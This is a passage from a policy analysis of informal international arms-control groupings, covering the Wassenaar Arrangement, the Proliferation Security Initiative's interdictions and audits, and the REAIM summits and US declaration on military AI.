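The arrangement publishes more than its reputation suggests. In *General Debate Statement*, György Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat, called the control lists "a public good" and mentioned 25 published guides to good practice and regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. Anyone can read the lists and compare them with a member's national law, which is how Privacy International noticed the gap in South Africa's.

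Almost nothing is public about the decisions that follow. Under the Initial Elements, the information that members exchange is confidential, as is any use or discussion of it. Outsiders cannot see which licences a government refused, whether another member then made the sale, or whether a government sends in its reports. The transparency that the founders included among the arrangement's purposes is between governments.

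Some export figures are available from other sources. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) puts the dual-use exports that EU countries authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion, about 3% of the EU's goods exports outside the bloc. That total doesn't show whether a particular sale was wise. The Arrangement's arms categories are based on those of the public UN Register of Conventional Arms, so researchers can sometimes trace a delivery there. However, reporting to the register is voluntary, and many governments skip years.

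Even members learn a limited amount from the arrangement's information exchange. It has no inspectors, and each government reports on its own conduct. Governments are also likely to be careful about what they share with a group that includes Russia, much as Britain hesitated to tell the Soviet Union what it knew about Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to tell who is responsible when members disagree. In Geneva, campaigners and journalists could report within hours that Russia had objected to a single verb, and governments that wanted a treaty could name the state that had stopped it. In Vienna, the Commission can blame Russia in general terms, but outsiders cannot establish which proposals Russia blocked, what reasons it gave, or whether another government was content to let Russia take the blame.

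## Did the Proliferation Security Initiative change what states do?

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement decide which goods need an export licence. The Proliferation Security Initiative asks governments to find and stop goods already in transit, so it is a more direct test of whether an informal group can change what officials do.

### The So San and the founding principles

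On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped a freighter, the So San, in the Arabian Sea. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström, 2005) reports that the freighter was carrying 15 short-range ballistic missiles from North Korea, hidden under sacks of cement, along with 23 containers of nitric acid, which rocket engines use to burn their fuel.

The United States had asked Spain to make the stop. The legal ground was that the ship, registered in Cambodia, was flying no flag, although sources disagree about that. Dunne (2013), who studied the initiative for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that checking a ship's nationality hardly justifies searching its hold. In any case, Yemen had bought the missiles legally, and no law allowed anyone to confiscate them. Spain handed the ship over to the American authorities, who let it sail on and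 deliver the missiles.

President George W. Bush announced the initiative in Krakow on 31 May 2003. Eleven governments met in Madrid, Brisbane and Paris over the summer (Persbo, 2003, *Prospects for the 16–17 December 2003 PSI meeting in Washington*). They agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles on 4 September.

In the statement, which is about two pages long, participants commit to stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern". They also promise to exchange information quickly, strengthen their laws, and take specific actions such as searching their own ships, inspecting suspect cargo in their ports and refusing overflight to suspect aircraft.

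The founders were few and thought alike, which helps explain the speed, but they promised very little. Governments act only as far as their existing law permits. They commit only to "seriously consider" letting a foreign navy board their ships, the point that had mattered most in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* attributes the general wording partly to other countries' early worries about sovereignty and free passage, and partly to American officials' preference for an informal arrangement. Most of the statement would fail the first section's test of a norm, because a government can consider a request and refuse it without breaking a commitment. The governments' promise not to transport such cargoes themselves is an exception.

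### How an interdiction works

An interdiction usually starts when one government learns, often from its intelligence services, that a particular container holds parts for a weapons programme, and tells a government that can stop it. Participants keep no common list of suspects. The government that receives the request decides whether the information amounts to reasonable suspicion, and the threshold varies a good deal. Some customs services need evidence of an actual offence. Others have to pay the costs if the cargo turns out to be innocent, which Dunne thinks has made them reluctant to look for suspicious shipments at all.

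On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, apart from a few exceptions such as piracy and ships without a nationality. Outside those exceptions, a navy needs the flag state's consent to board and search a ship. The navy may also ask the owner to divert the ship to a friendly port, which is often easier because customs officers there can unload and open containers under their own law.

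Seizure is the last step, and the authorities can seize cargo only if it breaks a law. They may then dispose of the goods or send them back to the exporting country. If the cargo breaks no law, they have to let it go, as the United States did with the So San.

Dunne found that the vast majority of interdictions involve containers of dual-use goods that are about to be exported or are being moved from one ship to another. The initiative was publicly associated with naval boardings, and its early exercises rehearsed them, but few countries have a navy able to stop ships far from home, and customs officers can intercept goods in port with less legal trouble.

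### No new legal power

The initiative created none of the powers that these steps rely on. Cambodia has since endorsed the principles, but if the So San sailed again under its flag, Spain would still need Cambodia's permission to board and could seize the missiles only if they broke Cambodian law. Dunne finds no international legal basis for such a seizure before 2006, when the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea. Even those sanctions would help only if Cambodia had written them into its own law.

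Abbott and Faude (2020) note in *Low-Cost Institutions* that the founders chose the initiative over trying to amend the law of the sea, which left them without authority to stop weapons shipments on the high seas. An amendment would have needed the agreement of many states that value free passage, so the founders probably could not have obtained that authority anyway.

The United States filled part of the gap with ship-boarding agreements, which are binding deals with individual flag states that name contact points and set a procedure for quickly giving permission to board. It modeled them on its earlier agreements against drug smuggling. Liberia signed first, in February 2004, and there were eleven agreements by 2012. They cover many ships despite their small number, because Liberia and Panama, which both signed, have the two largest registers of foreign-owned ships.

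The eleven boarding agreements are the clearest case of a commitment hardening in the initiative's history. They turned a vague promise to consider consent into a legal procedure, though only between the United States and one country at a time. When Dunne wrote, no other leading participant had signed such an agreement, and there was no public record of how many boardings had taken place under the eleven.

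### Did it stop the BBC China?

American officials' favourite example was the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya in autumn 2003. The parts came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology for profit. American and British intelligence agencies learned of the shipment, German authorities contacted the owner, and a US Navy ship escorted the vessel to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. The BBC China docked at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October, where the captain received the numbers of the containers to unload, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) recounts. Five containers came off, holding thousands of components. Kerr (2005) adds that the searchers missed some parts, which later reached Libya.

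Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, and John Bolton, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, both credited the initiative with stopping the ship.

Boese reported otherwise in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005). John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the operation, called it "separate" and said it grew out of earlier work on Khan's network. A foreign official confirmed this, describing the seizure as in the spirit of the initiative but not part of it. Rice then said instead that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, argued that it was impossible to say whether any given operation belonged to the initiative, and that the question did not matter.

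Wolf's account is more convincing because he was in office during the operation and was contradicting a claim that flattered the administration. The dates also support his account, since the principles were only a month old when the ship docked and the intelligence agencies had been following Khan for much longer. Officials from the four governments involved had been meeting all summer, which may have made the phone calls easier, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

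In May 2008 the US government described five other interdictions to foreign officials. Boese, in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, set out the details.

| Date | Cargo and destination | What a government did | Law cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for a heavy-water reactor, to Iran | Refused an export licence | National export controls |
| November 2006 | Steel plates usable in missiles, to Iran | Stopped them in transit and returned them | Security Council Resolution 1696 |
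| February 2007 | Equipment for testing missile parts, to Syria | Seized it in port and returned it | None given |
| April 2007 | An ingredient of solid rocket fuel, to Iran | Diverted it to port and returned it | Resolution 1737 |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo, from North Korea to Syria | Refused overflight | Resolution 1718 |

None of the five cases involved boarding a ship at sea. In four of them the shipment already conflicted with national law or a Security Council resolution, so Boese notes that there is no way to know whether governments would have cooperated without the initiative. One American official that June counted as a success any occasion when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition the initiative would almost certainly succeed, because participants were already stopping such shipments before it existed.

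### What the auditors and researchers found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined American participation three times between 2006 and 2012. GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012) concluded that nobody could tell how far the activities had met their goal, because the agencies had no measures of results. The FBI's indicator was taking part in at least one exercise a year. The State Department aimed for 100 endorsing states in 2009, missed that target, and set no target for the next two years.

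Officials told the auditors why they did not count interdictions. The initiative builds the capacity to carry them out, but "actual interdictions are not performed as part of PSI". They also could not credit successful seizures to it, because many other programmes pursue the same goal. Vabulas and Snidal, however, write that the initiative has organized significant seizures of weapons shipments. Both accounts might be true if participants coordinated seizures informally through people they met at exercises, but the officials' account seems more reliable, because they were closer to the operations and would have had reason to claim credit for any seizures.

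They also fairly pointed out that a rise in interdictions could mean that customs services had improved or that smugglers had become busier. Even the exercises are difficult to count. Dunne found no exercises in 2011 on the State Department's calendar, while GAO lists seven that year, most of them short scenarios inside larger American military exercises.

GAO's auditors suggested a way to measure the initiative's effect. An agency could record how many officials it trained, ask them afterwards what they had learned, and then check whether their countries changed their laws. The State Department rejected the recommendation, partly because it did not want to "grade" participants. Congress ended the annual reports on the initiative in 2015, and GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, although the State Department still said performance measures were not possible. Any group that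 holds joint exercises on military AI will have the same difficulty measuring their effect unless, before the first exercise, it records what its members can do.

Independent researchers have been cautious in judging the initiative. Dunne thinks compiling yearly statistics on interdictions is unfeasible, since most depend on intelligence that governments will not reveal, and would instead judge the initiative by how well it prepares states to act when asked. The record on preparation is mixed. Participants have had a handbook on organizing a national response since 2007, and many have named contact points, but a programme to share tools and expertise, begun in 2011, had made no visible difference by 2013. Durkalec, in a 2012 paper available from SIPRI, considered the initiative a qualified success but accepted that nobody could assess its effectiveness objectively. A RUSI article for the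 twentieth anniversary of the BBC China seizure found no later interdiction "quite as significant".

The initiative has probably made some governments better prepared. It gave customs, legal and military officials a reason to meet and discover gaps in their own laws, at low cost. The Pentagon, which paid for much of the American part, reported spending about $519,000 in one year. It is unknown whether the initiative increased the number of dangerous cargoes stopped.

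### Objections from outside

China, India and Pakistan have questioned whether the initiative and its interdictions are legal. Much of the argument is about innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial waters so long as they do not threaten its peace or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists twelve activities that make passage not innocent, and carrying weapons of mass destruction is not among them. Most states conclude that a coastal state may not board a ship that is only passing through, but some think it may adopt laws that allow boarding.

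Participants reply that the principles permit only what international law already permits. That is true of the text, but the text does not settle what the law permits, and the initiative lets each participant interpret the law for itself. A state that took the broader view of innocent passage could board a ship in its waters and describe this as consistent with the principles, though there is no known case of a state doing so. The objectors have also been less hostile in practice than in speeches. All three sent officials to the fifth-anniversary conference in Washington in 2008, and Dunne describes states that have not endorsed the principles as regular partners, citing, for example, American contacts with China about North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace.

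The complaint about selective use is harder to answer. Under the principles, the participants in an operation decide for themselves which countries are "of proliferation concern". Washington applied the label to Iran, North Korea and Syria but not to India or Pakistan, although both had built covert networks to buy nuclear technology. American officials explained that the end user is what counts. This defence is candid, but it in effect concedes the complaint, because it makes the rule depend on who is buying. India objected to the initiative even though the distinction favoured it.

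The Nautilus Institute's *The Proliferation Security Initiative in Perspective* traces most of the initiative's shortcomings to its ad hoc design and to the United States running it from outside the UN. It proposes a neutral body to assess the intelligence and decide which shipments to stop. Such a body would be fairer, but states could no longer act quickly without asking anyone else, which was what the founders cared about most. Governments would also have to share their intelligence with it. If the Security Council made the decisions, China and Russia could veto them.

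A few governments have changed their minds. Malaysia, where a factory made the centrifuge parts found on the BBC China, had not endorsed the principles by April 2013 but is now on the official list. Vietnam is also on the list.

### Links to binding law

The founders promised to strengthen international law where necessary, and two binding texts soon followed. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which created the export-control duty mentioned earlier and requires states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups. In October 2005 governments adopted a protocol to the main convention on crimes against shipping. The protocol makes it an offence to carry such weapons by sea and sets rules for boarding a suspect ship with the flag state's consent.

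The initiative was more a parallel effort to Resolution 1540 than a cause of it. Both came from the same American policy, and Bush asked the Security Council for the resolution in September 2003, the same month the initiative's founders agreed on its principles. The United States wanted the text to endorse interdiction, but China objected, and the Council settled for a call to cooperate against trafficking under national and international law. If anything, the initiative's reputation weakened that part of the resolution. Since then, the resolution has influenced the initiative more than the reverse, because it requires states to have the export laws that interdictions in port depend on.

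There is a better case that the initiative influenced the 2005 protocol. Dunne writes that the protocol's boarding rules reflected the American ship-boarding agreements, several of which were already signed. However, the initiative was not the origin of the whole protocol, because governments had begun revising the convention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The protocol took effect in 2010, but several of the initiative's leading members had still not ratified it by 2013. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* suggests making ratification a condition of joining the leading group.

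The initiative's informal commitment became binding in boarding procedures, where the United States was willing to negotiate with one flag state after another and could bring the results to the wider negotiation. It did not become binding where a rival held a veto. Sanctions on North Korea have provided more legal force than either text for stopping the cargoes that worried the founders. After the Security Council tightened those sanctions in 2017, Proliferation Security Initiative partners issued a joint statement supporting their enforcement.

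### The core, the ring and the present

The eleven founders brought in Canada, Norway, Russia and Singapore in 2004. The following year they replaced their core group with an Operational Experts Group, which plans the exercises and settles procedural questions by consensus. It had 21 members by the end of 2010. Other states take part by publicly endorsing the principles, without needing anyone's approval.

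This arrangement let a few governments write the text quickly and then collect support for it, but it left most supporters with little to do. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) reported that more than 70 endorsing states were not invited to the planning meetings, and that these states had hosted or co-hosted only 6 of the 36 exercises held in five years. When the FBI trained foreign police to recognize weapons materials in 2006, it invited only the leading countries. The United States and its partners responded with regional meetings, and at one in Australia in September 2010, 8 of the 17 delegations came from outside the leading group. The experts' group still had no African member.

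That imbalance matters less for stopping cargo than it would for writing rules. A port official in an endorsing state can act on a tip without having attended a planning meeting. But smugglers choose ports where controls are weak, and Dunne argued that the initiative should aim its help at countries on smuggling routes, including those with large shipping registers and busy transit ports. The State Department treated the number of endorsing states as a key sign of the initiative's health, but that number does not show whether the initiative directed help to those countries.

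Endorsements have continued to grow, from 102 in April 2013 to 116 on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024), dated 19 November of that year. Nine of the fifteen new endorsers are African, including Nigeria and Ghana. Russia, a member of the core since 2004, is missing from the list, which gives no explanation. Its absence has not stopped the others from working together, since no operation ever needed its consent, but the initiative has lost the only participant that was also a major rival of the United States.

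How much the participants still do is less certain. South Korea hosted a twentieth-anniversary meeting on Jeju Island in May 2023, alongside an exercise. Evidence from after the 2024 list is lacking, so the initiative may be continuing quietly or may have become largely dormant. It would be hard for outsiders to tell which, because the initiative has no secretariat, budget or annual report.

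## What have informal initiatives on military AI achieved so far?

Informal groupings such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Proliferation Security Initiative deal with goods that cross borders. Since 2023, governments have also used informal cooperation to influence how armed forces use AI. They have produced four main texts, three at the REAIM summits and one written by the United States. States choose whether to endorse each text, so a state that dislikes one can stay out but cannot stop others from supporting it.

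The first section's test requires a norm to be precise, accepted by the states that matter, followed even when that puts a state at a disadvantage, and cited against those who break it. The texts have become more precise, but they have lost the support of the two leading military powers. There is very little public evidence on whether anyone follows or cites them.

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | United States | China |
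|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague) | February 2023 | 57 or 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration (US-led) | February 2023, revised that November | 58 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

### The REAIM summits

About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups came to The Hague for the first summit. According to *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024), the 57 states behind the Call to Action included China and every EU country except Austria and Ireland. The call's nine actions were mostly about dialogue, research and exchanging good practice, so governments gave up little by endorsing it.

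South Korea hosted the second summit with Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the summit's Blueprint as a list of 20 actions that extended the discussion beyond weapons to decision-support systems, cyber operations and electronic warfare. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse the Blueprint. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

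Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026, having planned it for September 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed the declaration on the day (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). Others signed later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45.

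These informal summits are large. The 2026 summit drew nearly twice as many governments as the Nuclear Suppliers Group has members. Governments can decline to endorse a summit's text but cannot veto it, which can explain why the hosts have managed to publish one every time despite the number of participants. The drawback is that the states with the most advanced systems can also decline, as they did in 2026.

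### Why the United States and China stayed out

China endorsed the 2023 text but has declined both since, whereas the United States supported every text before declining the one in 2026. Waldersee's report gives no official reason for either country's refusal.

American policy probably explains why the United States withheld its support from the 2026 text. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) connects the decision to the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration complains that "too many" international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulation. The 2026 text is not regulation, and much of it resembles the Pentagon's own earlier guidance, so the administration probably objected more to the kind of forum than to the contents. There is even less evidence about China's reasons. Javadi and Onderco suggest that in 2023 the organizers kept China's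 support partly by leaving the American declaration out of their own text, but that does not explain why China later withheld it.

The wider fall in endorsements has several possible causes. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear giving their adversaries an advantage.

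The Spanish list helps somewhat in choosing between them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing, though they had endorsed the 2023 text, as had every other EU country except Austria and Ireland. Four of the five border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, which fits both the explanation about Washington and the one about adversaries. But Ukraine, which has the most urgent reason to fear limits on its weapons, did endorse, as did Austria and Ireland. Worry about relations with Washington therefore seems the stronger explanation for the five absences, although none of those governments has to give its reasons.

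### What the 2026 text contains

Most of *Pathways to Action*, which REAIM published after the Spanish summit, concerns what defence ministries should do at home. It recommends that they carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and put testing requirements into their procurement rules. Each system should be linked to the uses it was tested for, and operators should receive structured training before they use it in operations. Armed forces should keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents. The paper also encourages governments to name a senior official for responsible AI.

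Some of these points are precise enough to make a breach recognizable. A commander who uses a system for a task it was not tested on clearly departs from the text, and anyone can find out whether a government has named an official. Other wording leaves states wide discretion. Human involvement should be "appropriate", states should "consider" risk assessments, and the endorsing states "invite" others to do everything on the list.

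The section on data covers theft, poisoning and other tampering, but not stale records like the one behind the Minab strike. The text contains no recommendation to check the age of target data.

International measures take up less space. States could voluntarily exchange their methods for legal review, hold table-top exercises, visit one another's centres of expertise and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

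In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the text with the five core recommendations of GC REAIM, the expert commission. The text includes only two, on respect for law and ethics and on human responsibility. It leaves out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS attributes the nuclear omission to the nuclear-armed states, which dislike conditions on their arsenals, and the other two to the cost of running new bodies. Both explanations are plausible, and Britain, France and Pakistan, which endorsed the text, have nuclear weapons.

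### The American declaration

On 16 February 2023, as the Hague summit closed, the United States published its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Javadi and Onderco think this surprised the summit's organizers. Few states endorsed the first version. Some states objected to a clause on AI in nuclear command and control because they thought it legitimized nuclear weapons, so American officials removed the clause. The revised version had 32 endorsers at the start of November 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024. They ranged from Britain and Japan to Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024).

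The Declaration has ten measures. Endorsing states should give their AI systems well-defined uses, test them throughout their life cycles and be able to shut them down if they behave in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems. People who use the systems, or approve their use, need enough training to resist automation bias (over-reliance). The endorsing states also promised to carry out these measures and publish "appropriate information" about how they were doing so.

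Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, go through the declaration line by line. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop it. They explain that the measure on bias came from the Pentagon's own ethical principles. The measure on senior oversight has a much stricter American counterpart, a directive that requires senior review of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In the declaration, this became a duty to oversee "effectively and appropriately". Steene and Jenks also make clear that only a state's own defence staff need to be able to audit its systems, so one endorsing state cannot check another.

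American officials wanted more than a list of principles, so they held a first plenary meeting at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024. *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), published by CISSM, the university centre that co-hosted the meeting, reports 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online. The meeting was closed and only governments took part. Fourteen of the 60 countries were observers that had not endorsed the text. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* describes the three working groups that came out of the meeting.

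| Working group | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards such as a way to switch a system off |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training, documentation, appropriate care |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal review, senior officials' role, unintended bias |

This initiative came closer than anything else in military AI to the informal organizations described in the third section, because it had a defined membership, a shared text and a plan for regular meetings. The working groups would report to a yearly plenary, which other endorsing states would take turns hosting.

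A second plenary never took place. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) reports that all efforts to advance the Declaration paused when the administration changed in early 2025. Harjani describes a pause, not a withdrawal, so the 58 endorsements presumably still stand, but no other government has taken over the meetings. Javadi and Onderco had warned a year earlier that the American election could disrupt such initiatives. Under Vabulas and Snidal's rule, a body in this condition would count as existing for ten years.

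The United States has meanwhile moved towards adopting military AI faster. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga 2026) describes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The 30-day target does not strictly contradict the Declaration, because testing only has to be "appropriate and rigorous", but it is hard to see how a military could rigorously test a new model for many different uses in that time. Party alone does not explain the change, since the Pentagon adopted the ethical principles behind the Declaration during Trump's first term.

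The Minab strike gave endorsing states an obvious occasion to invoke the Declaration. Its measure on training and automation bias is meant to prevent the kind of over-reliance on Maven that was reported, yet no endorsing government appears to have cited it publicly. Most endorsers are American allies with their own reasons to keep quiet, and the investigators' report remains unpublished. Their silence still counts against the Declaration as a norm, because the measure already existed and the country in question was the United States, which wrote it.

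### Smaller groups of allies

The REAIM texts and the Declaration each have dozens of endorsers, so any evidence that small groups are better at turning principles into practice should come from the smaller groups in which American allies work together.

The AI Partnership for Defense is about the closest thing military AI has to an informal minilateral grouping. The Pentagon started it in 2020 to bring together defence officials from about a dozen allied and partner countries. Very little about its work is public. In March 2024 a Pentagon official told an industry panel that it was one of the reasons for optimism about responsible AI, but no published results show whether its members now test or buy anything differently.

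NATO has achieved more. In 2021 its members, then 30, agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI. According to the online journal Just Security, the principles led to a review board for data and AI and to work on a certification standard. Certification could change procurement, because a supplier whose system fails can lose a sale. But NATO is a treaty organization with a large permanent staff, so its progress is little evidence that informal groupings work. If anything, it suggests that turning principles into standards takes dedicated staff. NATO has since acquired a version of Maven, and the public cannot tell whether anyone checked it against the certification standard.

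Other allied work is mainly about fighting together. In 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States, the three members of the AUKUS security partnership, flew a joint swarm of drones and exchanged AI models. In November 2026 Euronews reported a bilateral project in *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI* (2026). Partners who share models need to know how well those models were tested, so projects like these may also spread testing methods. They could spread one country's mistakes too. Ariga notes that a poorly managed dataset from a single partner can corrupt a model that all of them use.

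### Signs of change inside armed forces

The public record contains no clear case of a state that changed how it tests or buys military AI, or how it trains people to use it, because of a REAIM text or the Declaration. This is partly because defence ministries rarely publish their test procedures, and partly because leading endorsers already had most of the practices in the informal texts. The Pentagon's directive and ethical principles, NATO's principles and the national policies of several allies all came before 2023. France set up an agency for military AI in 2024, but Grantland and colleagues trace it to a strategy from 2019.

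The best evidence of an effect comes from countries that were further behind. One American official told Breaking Defense that the 2024 plenary had forced governments to work out whom to send and which agencies should be represented. That is a small gain, but a ministry needs someone responsible for military AI before it can carry out any of the ten measures. Delegates also saw the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online guides that officials can use to check a project. The official who designed it reported an enthusiastic response, but it is not on record whether any of those governments adopted the toolkit.

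The 58 states promised to publish information about implementation, but no regular series of reports has appeared. If each state had described its testing rules once a year, researchers could have tracked the changes and answered much of the question of what the initiatives have achieved.

Endorsement risks becoming what Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, call "norm signalling", where states adopt a norm for the sake of reputation without changing their behaviour. Sweijs and Romansky also hold that a norm spreads more easily when others can verify and enforce it, but neither the summit texts nor the Declaration provides for verification or enforcement. Governments that endorse these texts can still put capability first. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and endorsed the 2026 text, but Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s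 Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, were still arguing for safeguards that October, after a new government had raised its ambitions for military AI.

### From the summits to the General Assembly

The clearest achievement of the REAIM hosts is the resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea put to the UN General Assembly two months after the Seoul summit. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI. Palayer and Bruun find that it kept the spirit of the Seoul text but dropped a reference to weapons of mass destruction. Kenya, another of the Seoul hosts, belonged to the core group behind the UN resolutions on military AI.

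More than 160 states voted for its successor in 2025, supporting a discussion that began at the summits, while 45 endorsed the latest summit text. Voting for more discussion is much easier than endorsing particular practices, but the vote shows that most governments accept military AI as a proper subject for international attention. Dee's research on nuclear diplomacy suggested that outside groups win acceptance by bringing their work back to a wider body, and the summit hosts did so within two years.

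António Guterres's 2025 report on military AI records the objection that initiatives outside the UN fragment the field. Palayer and Bruun report that Russia voted against the 2024 resolution on similar grounds, arguing that it would split the work of the Geneva expert group, used unclear terms, and reflected the views of a group that did not include all states.

Sweijs and Romansky counted at least seven international initiatives dedicated to military AI by 2024. Because of this fragmentation, a small foreign ministry cannot follow them all, and a government can put its effort into whichever one requires the least of it. The two texts of February 2023 are an example. The United States launched its Declaration at a summit it did not host, then spent months recruiting endorsers for a second list of overlapping principles.

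The initiatives have not produced conflicting rules. The 2026 summit text acknowledges the Assembly's resolutions and the Geneva talks, and its recommendations on decision-support systems fall outside the Geneva group's mandate. RSIS disagrees with commentators who blamed the UN track for the drop in endorsements at A Coruña, because the same two governments sponsored both processes.

It also matters who makes the objection. Russia raised it against a resolution in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, and its argument would protect its veto in Geneva whether or not fragmentation did any harm. Iran's complaint in 2023 that the Dutch hosts had left it out is harder to dismiss, because uninvited states cannot influence a text that others will later present as common ground. The hosts have tried to address this through regional consultations. Kenya's Ministry of Defence reports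 in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) that representatives of 17 African countries attended one in Nairobi in August 2025. However, only four African states are on the Spanish list of endorsers.

The UN discussions have broad membership but little content so far. Harjani points out that, unlike the summit texts, neither Guterres's report nor the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva identified specific points of agreement among states. That is a reason to keep both the summits and the UN discussions, at least until governments are willing to discuss testing or legal review in detail at the UN.

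### Should middle powers lead?

With the United States and China standing back, several researchers want middle powers to take over, meaning states such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Kenya that have diplomatic weight and capable armed forces but cannot dominate the field. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, point out that such states created the REAIM process. They recommend that REAIM take on the capacity-building work of the stalled Declaration without worrying too much about whether the great powers participate. Horowitz served in the Pentagon when it issued the Declaration, so the proposal is partly a plan to rescue that work. The proposal is sensible because most armed forces want to know how to use AI safely and can learn from one another without Washington or Beijing.

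Ariga's plan relies on economic leverage. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and other components for AI, depends on allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands for equipment and materials. Ariga suggests that these countries agree on common standards for testing, documentation and incident reporting, then make compliance a condition of joint projects and shared computing. Unlike an endorsement, a standard attached to procurement would have consequences, and companies that sell to several countries would have a reason to meet it everywhere.

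The weak point is that the dependence is mutual. Ariga compares military AI with the F-35 fighter, whose foreign operators rely on software and data that the United States controls. Allies that buy American AI systems may end up using products that never went through the safeguards those allies have publicly endorsed. It is also hard to imagine governments that rely on Washington for their defence threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment over testing standards. Ariga sees an opening in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to remove limits on military use of its models. But the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which is discouraging for a smaller ally considering its own conditions.

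If a norm is meant to restrain the largest arsenals, acceptance by middle powers alone would not be enough. Washington and Beijing are still discussing military AI, but with each other. According to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary said in November that the two countries' leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions.

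That objection is weaker if the purpose is to improve the endorsing states' own behavior. Ukraine and Türkiye make and use large numbers of drones, and Britain, France and South Korea are investing heavily in military AI. Better testing in those five armed forces would prevent some accidents whatever the superpowers did.

Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants the meeting to focus on carrying out existing commitments. Harjani would go further and stop treating a new document as the main goal. Harjani proposes working groups on specific issues, a permanent place for industry and more training through regional bodies. The working groups would revive the most practical part of the American Declaration, but a government would need to fund and sustain them between summits, and the REAIM states have so far declined to set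 up anything permanent.

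## Can rival powers reduce AI risks through informal channels?

Middle powers can improve how their own armed forces test AI, but they can do little to stop two nuclear-armed rivals from misreading each other's AI systems in a crisis. Only the rivals can reduce that danger, though they have the least reason to trust each other.

Small groups usually choose members who already agree. When a rival is a member, as Russia is of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the others can often act without it. But a rule meant to keep two militaries from starting a war by accident works only if both follow it.

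How much trust a rule needs depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Suppose two governments each decide whether to give up a dangerous practice. If both give it up, each scores 4. If both continue, each scores 2. If only one gives it up, it scores 0 and its rival scores 3. A government that thinks its rival will give up the practice with probability *p* expects 4*p* from giving it up and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from continuing, so giving it up is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If continuing alone scores 5 instead of 3, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and continuing is always better in a single round, however much the two sides trust each other.

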